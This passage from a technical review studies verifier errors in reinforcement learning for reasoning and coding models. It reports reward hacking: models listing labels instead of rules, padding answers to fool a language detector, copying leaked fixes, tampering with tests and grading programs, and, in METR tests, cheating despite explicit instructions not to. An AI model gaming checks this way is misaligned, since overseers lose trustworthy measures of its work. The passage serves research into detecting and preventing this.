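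GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which the errors change too. The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is therefore $J/\sigma$. The same error rates reduce this gap from 2 to 1.41, or by 30%, on a problem that the model solves half the time, and from 3.33 to 1.86, or by 44%, on one that it solves 10% of the time. Random errors thus reduce the gap more on hard problems than the factor $J$ alone would.

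### Experiments with random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to predict whether training will raise or lower accuracy. In its model, accuracy rises towards 100% if $J$ is positive, stays the same if $J$ is zero, and falls towards zero if $J$ is negative. Random errors that leave $J$ positive slow learning but don't change the final accuracy.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and corrupting the test results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. The base model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

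| $J$ | Rate of accepted errors | Rate of rejected correct answers | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction correctly. The claim about where training ends is less certain, because no corrupted run caught up with the clean one in the time available, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether any would have. Training with a KL penalty is also an exception in their theory. It settles at a balance point that depends on $J$, so training longer would not close the gap.

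Accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones at the same $J$, and $J/\sigma$ may explain why. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is about 1.6 if the verifier's only errors are rejecting correct answers, and 0.7 if its only errors are accepting wrong ones. With groups of eight rollouts, these gaps are much closer, at roughly 0.75 and 0.60, because most groups contain no passing answer when the verifier wrongly rejects.

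Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report a better-known result in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

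With 40% of rewards reversed, $J$ is 0.2, so the theory predicts some learning. But in another of their experiments, they ignored the answers entirely and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", and accuracy peaked at 70.21% before declining. Most of the improvement evidently didn't require information about which answers were right, so the small loss from reversed rewards is weak evidence of how well the model could learn something that did require it.

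Plesner and colleagues ran a similar test on programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a group of rollouts. The average score late in training was 0.890 with clean rewards. It stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and was two points lower at 30%. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

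Reversing a whole group is also a mild error. It negates every advantage in the group, so if reversals happen with probability $p$, the average advantage is still $1 - 2p$ times the clean one. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing individual rollouts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, though they had only two runs with individual reversals. Lv and colleagues had argued that individual reversals would matter less than whole-group ones.

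A likely reason is that individual reversals create a signal where there should be none. If all eight rollouts are correct, reversing the whole group gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing. Reversing each rollout with probability 10% gives them different rewards 57% of the time, and if just one is marked as a failure, it gets an advantage of −2.65 despite being correct. These false signals cancel out on average, but they make each update noisier, and groups in which every rollout is correct become more common as the model improves.

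Other experiments found much larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning. They also describe work by El Mansouri and colleagues (2025) in which independent random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That training used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, without GRPO's usual clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points, so the set-up accounts for part of the loss.

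How well training tolerates wrong labels also depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the training labels corrupted, but Llama deteriorated at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests it was memorising the wrong answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that models tolerated bad rewards only on tasks they were already good at. Much of the reported robustness may therefore come from what Qwen learned in pretraining.

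### Why systematic errors are different

A policy can't learn to cause a random error. If every wrong response has a 20% chance of passing, no kind of wrong response has a higher expected reward than any other, and with a positive $J$ the policy can increase its expected reward only by being right more often. With a systematic error, wrong responses of a particular kind can pass every time. The policy is then rewarded as much for those responses as for correct ones, so it can increase its reward without being right more often.

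The verifier's error rate also changes as the model's responses change. Suppose a verifier's only mistake is passing any response that contains a certain word, and 1% of the model's wrong responses contain it. At the start of training, $J$ is 0.99. If the model learns to use the word in every response, every wrong response passes and $J$ falls to zero. Measuring $J$ before training would not have revealed this problem. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse completely even when the verifier initially accepts a very small share of wrong responses.

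An average over problems can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a verifier is perfect on 85 problems out of 100 and exactly backwards on the other 15. If the model's success rate is the same on all of them, the overall $J$ is again 0.7, but training on the 15 pushes the model further and further from the right answers. Real wrong keys can come close to this if they match mistakes the model already tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang (2026) built keys from a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

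*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that errors in real test suites were concentrated on particular tasks. The suites had a positive $J$ overall and, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, the share of accepted errors did not grow during training. Yet close to half of the reward the suites gave wrongly went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance by analysing the code.

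Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model met a problem, which they say doesn't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. They also trained the same model with the tests replaced by language-model judges, which predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, against 0.900 for clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but a larger share of the programs accepted by the smaller judge were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, and they did not establish which of the judge's errors the model had learned to exploit.

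## Answer checks in mathematics and logic

An answer checker tests whether a model's long solution agrees with a short reference answer from the key. It finds the final answer in the solution, rewrites both answers in a standard form, and compares them. Each step involves design choices and can go wrong in its own way, as Xin (2026) stresses in *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four such checkers.

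### From a page of reasoning to a pass or a fail

A solution to the AIME problem about pairs of integers contains dozens of numbers, including 51, 67 and 117, so the checker usually extracts the answer from the required box. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

The next step, normalisation, removes differences that don't matter. A simple normaliser strips spaces and typesetting commands. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version for mathematical expressions, which repairs small syntax errors, unifies notation, simplifies algebra and makes units consistent.

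Suppose the answer key has "1/2" and the model answers "0.5". A checker that compares text rejects the answer unless its normaliser converts one form into the other, while a checker that evaluates both as numbers accepts it. Xin rewrote fractions as decimals and decimals as fractions, and found that a text-based checker from the DeepSeek-Math code rejected 25.4% of the rewritten answers.

Comparing numbers requires a tolerance, because a rounded decimal rarely equals a fraction exactly. One of Xin's checkers tries exact text first, then numbers, then symbolic algebra. At the second stage it accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $a^*$ if

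$$\frac{|a - a^*|}{|a^*|} \le 10^{-4}.$$

For a whole-number answer that is off by one, the left side is $1/|a^*|$, so the wrong answer passes whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. Of the off-by-one answers it judged in Xin's tests, the checker rejected all 1,081 with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references at or above it. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% is therefore just the share of these answers whose reference was 10,000 or more.

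Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems. In the AIME problem, a model that counts (0, 0) twice gets 118 instead of 117, and this checker rejects it. If the problem allowed integers from −10,000 to 10,000, the same mistake would give 11,668 instead of 11,667, and the checker would give it full reward.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to problems from four training sets. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. At least 99% of the answers that the checkers passed were correct (a precision of at least 0.99). The share of correct answers that they passed, called recall, averaged 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93 for the three checkers.

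These checkers therefore accepted few wrong answers but rejected between 7% and 14% of correct ones. One rejected answer was 45° where the key had $\pi/4$. The checkers accepted a smaller share of correct answers when the answers came from stronger models, and on general science questions the share fell to between 35% and 58%. Free-text answers are especially difficult to check with rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". A typical rule-based checker rejects the answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic."

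Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed a widely used checker, and asked two language models to grade them again. Both models judged 87,000 of the responses, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on one. The checker usually rejected correct answers because of differences in language, formatting or notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

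The paper's abstract describes the 38% as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of only those the checker rejected. The researchers sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in all. If most of the other responses were correct and the checker accepted them, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

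Xin's audit needed no graders. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewritten answer was an error. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it was meant to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
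| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it could not parse |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The two settings of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source checker, disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. With the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so most failures should be easy to fix. These percentages don't predict how often a checker fails in training, because real models don't produce all the answer variants equally often.

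A checker's error rate means little without a description of the answers it was tested on. Published figures for Math-Verify, for example, vary widely with the choice of test cases. Its recall was 0.93 in Huang and colleagues' tests, but in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) it was right in only 5.95% of 168 cases. The researchers had picked those cases because Math-Verify disagreed with a language-model judge on them.

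Rejecting correct answers also removes training signal. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on hard problems and used language models to grade every rollout a second time. Early in training, the checker rejected every rollout for 50% of the problems, while the language-model graders did so for only 35%. The model had solved the 15% of problems that account for the difference, but GRPO received no training signal from them. Gupta and Joshi report that the final average score was 51.82 with the ordinary checker and 54.46 when a second check recovered the wrongly rejected answers.

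*MiroMind-M1* (2025) adds that penalising correct answers can teach a model needlessly complicated reasoning. Its model, trained with an improved checker, wrote shorter solutions than a comparable model, but the two also differed in other ways.

### What a model learns from a format check

A model can avoid many of these rejections by changing how it writes its answers. Suppose all eight rollouts on a problem reach one half, but three write "1/2" and five write "0.5", and the checker accepts only "1/2". The three get an advantage of +1.29 and the five get −0.77. The mathematics is equally good in all eight, so notation is the only consistent difference that training can reinforce.

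Egashira and colleagues trained models to add decimal numbers using a deliberately broken checker. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers if the solution contained a common LaTeX command for displaying equations. The model first stopped using the command, then learned arithmetic, and became about as accurate as a model trained with a perfect checker.

In a more extreme run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Both models in the experiment still learned to pass. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B padded its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. Gupta and Joshi describe a milder case in which models learned to add an extra answer box to satisfy Math-Verify.

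A checker that accepts only boxed answers complicates the measurement of progress, because it rejects correct answers that are not boxed. Suppose a base model gets the right answer 50% of the time and boxes 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Its score is 30%. After training, it is right 55% of the time and always uses the box, so its score is 55%. Of the 25-point gain, 20 points come from using the box and 5 from better mathematics.

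Experiments suggest that learning the answer format can account for a large share of the gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites one that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any boxed expression, right or wrong. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Some of this rise may come from reinforcing habits the model already had, as with random rewards. The paper also cites a study which found that, during training, a model's accuracy rose far more when only answers in the required format counted than when answers in any format did.

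Formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement in test accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), accuracy closely followed the number of boxed answers, but on MATH-500 and two other benchmarks it kept rising after most answers had a box. A researcher can separate the effect of boxing from other improvements by grading the base model and the trained model twice, once accepting a correct answer only if it is boxed and once accepting it wherever it appears. An improvement in the second score can't come from boxing, but it could come from other habits, such as finishing before the length limit, so it is an upper bound on the improvement in mathematics.

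### Right answers from wrong arguments

An answer checker evaluates only the final answer, so it can reward faulty reasoning. For example, a problem might ask for the maximum number of regions formed by drawing all the chords between five points on a circle. A model works out that two, three and four points give 2, 4 and 8 regions, assumes that the number keeps doubling, and answers 16. This answer is correct and receives full reward, but the doubling rule is false because six points give 31 regions, not 32.

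Outcome rewards discourage bad arguments indirectly, because a method that often gives wrong answers earns less reward on average. The doubling rule, for example, would lose reward if the training set also included the six-point problem, where it fails. But an invalid method survives if it usually works on the training problems. Guessing a formula from small cases probably does work on many competition problems, because the people who write them like tidy patterns. Training could therefore strengthen the habit of guessing, even though a guess proves nothing, and the final-answer score wouldn't reveal it.

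A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so a grader has to read the argument itself. Chen, Yu and colleagues cite findings that two kinds of automatic grader, critic models and process reward models, do poorly at spotting errors in the long solutions that reasoning models write.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions. The grader had evidently been rewarding the wording as well as the logic. Their survey also reports that about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K, a large set of solution steps, are wrong. These results concern individual steps and competition solutions, so they don't give an error rate for grading complete proofs, but a grader that misses bad steps is unlikely to be reliable on whole proofs.

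### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

In some logic tasks the answer is a general rule that a program can run. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that several leading models passed such a check without finding a rule, even though asking for a rule should make the check harder to pass without reasoning.

Each task describes some trains, their cars and features such as colour. Some trains go east and the others go west. The model is explicitly prompted to find the underlying pattern and write a short logical rule that explains which trains go east. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which labels every train correctly without giving a general rule.

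The ordinary checker runs the model's answer and compares the labels, so it passes both the red-car rule and the list. Helff and colleagues call this an extensional check. Their alternative renames the trains and cars, keeps the colours and other features, and runs the same answer again. The red-car rule still works when train0 becomes t1, but the list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails after renaming.

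At a glance, some of the shortcuts looked like general rules. In one, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars, and then listed the cars by name.

They gave each model 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. For GPT-5-mini, they also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before answering.

| Reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini | Tasks solved with a rule that survived renaming | Shortcuts |
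| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | about 550 | 0 |
| Medium | about 680 | 32 |
| High | about 795 | 84 |

Most of the extra passes were real solutions, about 245 compared with 84 shortcuts. (The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 shortcuts at high effort.) Helff and colleagues may still be right to suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding ways around the check. The shortcuts were concentrated on the hardest tasks, which fits the idea that the model falls back on a list when it can't find a rule.

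GPT-5-nano produced 368 shortcuts, and the larger GPT-5 produced 4. The models not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced none. This contrast is limited evidence that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and the groups differ in many other ways. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced none, although OLMo-3.1, which had a longer RLVR run, produced 13.

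The best evidence about the cause comes from two training runs by Helff and colleagues. Both runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model and trained it on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One run used the ordinary check as its reward and the other used the renaming check. Helff and colleagues scored both runs with both checks, on a scale with a maximum reward of 10.

When the ordinary check was the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. When the renaming check was the reward, the gap stayed close to zero. Since only the reward differed, the weakness of the ordinary check caused the shortcuts in this model. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, and it is unknown whether larger models would behave the same way.

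Renaming removes one loophole but doesn't guarantee that a model has found the intended rule. A model could list each eastbound train by its complete description, such as "has a short red car and a long blue car", and the list would still pass after any renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would reveal the problem. Renaming works as a check because the designers knew in advance that names should not matter, and most mathematics problems lack a symmetry that can be used this way.

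### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel, a small program, rules out invalid arguments by checking every step of a formal proof. But a person or a model must first translate the problem into a formal statement, and the kernel doesn't check the translation.

Small errors in translation can change a problem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. The natural numbers include zero, so a theorem about all positive integers changes if the translator forgets to exclude zero. If the translated assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial.

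Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such defects in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts are not error rates, because the audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the five sets, so the same defect can count several times, and many warnings may be harmless. ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, accounted for 208 of the 398 certified defects.

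The defects can raise or lower scores. Two proving models solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. After the researchers corrected them, one model solved three and the other two. Other statements were easier than the original problems because the translation had left something out, and pass rates on these fell once people repaired them.

In training, a statement that is too easy to prove does more harm than one that is impossible to prove. An impossible statement only wastes computation, but a model can earn reward on a statement with contradictory assumptions by noticing the contradiction. If there are enough such statements, looking for contradictions becomes a useful way to earn reward.

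Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that an AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 by proving a formal version that was weaker than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. The proof was valid for the formal statement, so the kernel correctly accepted it.

The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let one command report success without producing a properly checked proof, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Proof files can also contain unproved axioms, which a model could cite, so a careful check lists every axiom a proof uses.

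A stricter kernel can't repair a bad translation, because checking a translation requires understanding the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the translation errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still has to compare each flagged statement with the original problem.

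## Test suites and graders in programming tasks

Test suites check a program's outputs, so differences in notation cause less trouble than in mathematics. The main risks are tests that miss a program's mistakes and graders that a model can pass without solving the task.

### A wrong program that passes its tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) includes a function that ChatGPT wrote for HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. The function should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version finds the shared elements, sorts them, then turns the result into a set to remove repeats. A Python set doesn't preserve order, so the last step can undo the sorting.

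| Input lists | Correct result | Function's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The function passes the first three rows, which are HumanEval tests. Standard Python happens to order a very small set of whole numbers by their remainders after division by eight. This leaves 2, 3 and 4 in order but puts 8 first, because its remainder is 0.

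More tests would make such luck less likely. A program that is wrong on a fraction $f$ of inputs passes $n$ randomly chosen tests with probability $(1-f)^n$. If it is wrong on 1% of inputs, it passes ten tests about 90% of the time, but passes 764 tests only about once in 2,000 tries. If it is wrong on one input in 10,000, it still passes all 764 tests 93% of the time.

Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests from an average of 9.6 per problem to 764, creating HumanEval+. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs, a program altered them repeatedly to produce more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass rate ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts per problem were counted. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on HumanEval+.

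The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues reduced the 764 tests per problem to about 16 that were nearly as effective as the full suite. A test writer who knows where programs tend to fail can therefore do much better than the formula for random tests suggests. Reference solutions also need checking, since Liu and colleagues found mistakes in some of HumanEval's.

### Bug fixes in real software

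HumanEval problems are a few lines long. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from public software projects. A model gets the bug report and the project's code and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The verifier then runs the tests that accompanied the project's own fix.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often such tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the real fix. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared each passing patch with the real fix on a set of inputs. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently.

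The first version of the audit reported a figure of 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi cite a similar 28.5% in their survey. But the first version counted any patch that passed the tests as an exploit, even if the patch was correct. On three of the 14 tasks behind the 28.6% figure, the only patches that passed were the real fix, which the attacking model was supposed to avoid.

The corrected rate still depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. A bug can have several good fixes, so Rajan also did a narrower count that included only differences on inputs the bug report describes.

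| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differed on any input | Tasks with a difference on an input from the bug report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without sight of the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

In the first two rows, the attacker saw the first 30 lines of the real fix, which a model in training normally wouldn't see. So the last row is probably the closest to what a capable model could do in training if it tried to pass without solving the task. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be quite different.

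An attack can reveal wrong patches that pass the tests, but a model doesn't start training by searching for them. Rajan therefore examined 873 solutions from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had kept these solutions because they passed the tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong. One of them removed the security checks from part of a login system.

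Language models judged 5.4% and 2.3% of the passing solutions in two other training sets to be wrong. The first figure rises to 10.5% when a second model's verdicts are added and a solution counts as wrong if either model rejects it. Even so, ordinary attempts evidently produce far fewer wrong solutions that pass the tests than deliberate attacks can.

The definition of an error can affect the measured error rate even more than the choice of reviewer. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another bug-fixing benchmark, and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This is a lower bound, because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only when there was a demonstrated difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. TestJack, an audit that examined other models and used a different rule, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark.

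### Tests that reject correct programs

The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs. In large software tasks, however, they seem to reject correct solutions at least as often as they accept wrong ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, and repaired or removed 480 of them. Of these, 403 had types of defect that can make correct solutions fail. Only 56 had tests that were too weak or instructions that gave away part of the solution.

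In one task, a program had to report the names of installed applications. The instructions led models to report "Sample.app", but a hidden test expected "Sample" because the project's own fix happened to drop ".app". No model had solved the task, but all five systems tested did once the instructions mentioned the ending.

These counts partly reflect what the researchers looked for and could repair. They examined the failures of strong models, which is a good way to find correct solutions that were wrongly rejected, but they did not write new tests. When Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired tasks, 23 still accepted a wrong patch, so a benchmark that has been repaired to accept correct solutions can still be easy to pass with incorrect ones.

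If a task's tests reject every correct solution, GRPO gets no signal from it, just as it gets none from a task that is too hard for the model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, found that badly specified tasks were much more common among those no rollout had solved, so a pass rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability.

Adding tests written by a language model can make a grader worse. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits, then ran them on the real fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the real fix. Some tried to load code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of what the documentation said. Unless such tests are checked against a known correct solution, they stop the grader from accepting wrong answers but make it reject correct ones.

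### Training on weak tests

The audits measure test suites, but not how training on them affects a model. Zhang tested that effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before seeing the results.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps, in two sets of runs that differed only in the tests used to decide the reward. One set used the original MBPP tests, about three per problem. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per problem. Each set had five random seeds. Zhang then evaluated every model on the same 292 other problems, using extra tests of the MBPP+ kind.

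The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On the final evaluation they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss below 1.5 points as harmless, and the largest loss in the interval was about half that. The weak original tests therefore made the model look much better in training but did not make it measurably worse.

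The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be roughly a third of the whole improvement from training. Both sets of runs improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP part of the exam and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the HumanEval+ part.

About 15% of the rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests. Since extra tests can be wrong too, Zhang classified all 2,821 of these apparent errors using written rules, and found that 47.6% of the programs were truly wrong. In most of the other cases, the extra tests had rejected acceptable code, used inputs that the problem excluded, or hit a time limit. The 47.6% estimate has a wide interval, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster on a few problems. The estimate was 68.8% under earlier rules, which counted more of the doubtful cases as wrong.

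The share of accepted errors among rewarded rollouts barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size, then did twelve further runs of 800 steps. The share didn't grow in any of these, though a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

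One reason is that GRPO gives every passing rollout in a group the same advantage. It favours errors only when all the passing rollouts are wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any passes. Zhang also sampled the three models before training and found that they already made most of the same characteristic mistakes, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes rather than introduced new ones.

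This makes accepted errors predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and calculated the share of those passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. The ranking of problems by this share closely matched their ranking by accepted errors during training, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. On the 77 problems this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. For the other two models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

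The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short problems and at most 800 steps. The average may also hide damage on particular problems. On exam problems whose original tests were weak, the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, but the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better. A scan of the accepted errors found no sign of attempts to cheat the grader, but Zhang's models wrote only short functions, and agents that work on whole software projects have many more opportunities to cheat.

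### Graders that a model can read or alter

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that contains the project's code and sometimes has internet access. The agent might find the official fix, read tests that were meant to stay hidden, or alter the tests or the program that runs them. Adding tests does little to prevent any of these. If the agent copies the official fix, the code is correct and the verifier accepts it. But the model earns the same reward as if it had worked out the fix itself, which is what the designer wanted it to learn.

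The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the training of a coding model. The tasks came from bugs that developers had already fixed in public, so the Qwen team removed each project's later history from the sandbox. As training continued, agents found other ways to retrieve the fixes from the internet. The team couldn't cut off the network completely because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked commands that tried to fetch a project's code, and manual inspection of rollouts showed that this effectively stopped the copying.

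*Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar leak. In one early training run, agents used exposed reference code in 12.33% of all rollouts on one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of the rewarded ones. A rollout that used the leak was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. Training will reinforce this behaviour unless somebody closes the leak, which the developers did.

Some attempts to cheat do not earn a reward. The Qwen team reviewed rollouts that another of its models, Qwen-Turbo, produced in sandboxes where the team had already closed the known leaks.

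| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate of those rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a known solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only the two ways of finding a solution outside the sandbox were associated with an above-average pass rate. Tampering was associated with a below-average rate, perhaps because the defences worked, or because agents tried it mainly on tasks they couldn't solve. The figures are correlations, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

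The same report compares training with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious rollouts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed 68.8% of the time, but 28.6 points of that came from rollouts that the monitor flagged, leaving 40.2% unflagged. The model trained with the monitor passed 61.1% of the time, with 0.6 points from flagged rollouts and 60.5% unflagged. In the run without the monitor, unflagged passes fell sharply late in training. Unlike the mistakes in Zhang's experiment, looking up solutions can earn reward on many different tasks, so training can spread the habit.

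The monitor was part of the training and also measured success, so the result probably looks better than it is. If the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed, those passes would count as honest. The comparison is still useful evidence about agents in training, an area where Gupta and Joshi found audits but no training studies.

Models can also consider cheating explicitly. Rogero reproduces reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training, including a plan to make a checking function approve everything.

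### What evaluations of finished models add

Most published cheating rates come from evaluations, in which a finished model attempts tasks and doesn't learn from the results. Rogero summarises several by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. In a test that METR published in June 2025, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. It cheated just as often when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and in 95% of attempts when the prompt asked it to use only the methods that the designer intended. The rates are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per prompt, so the differences may be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

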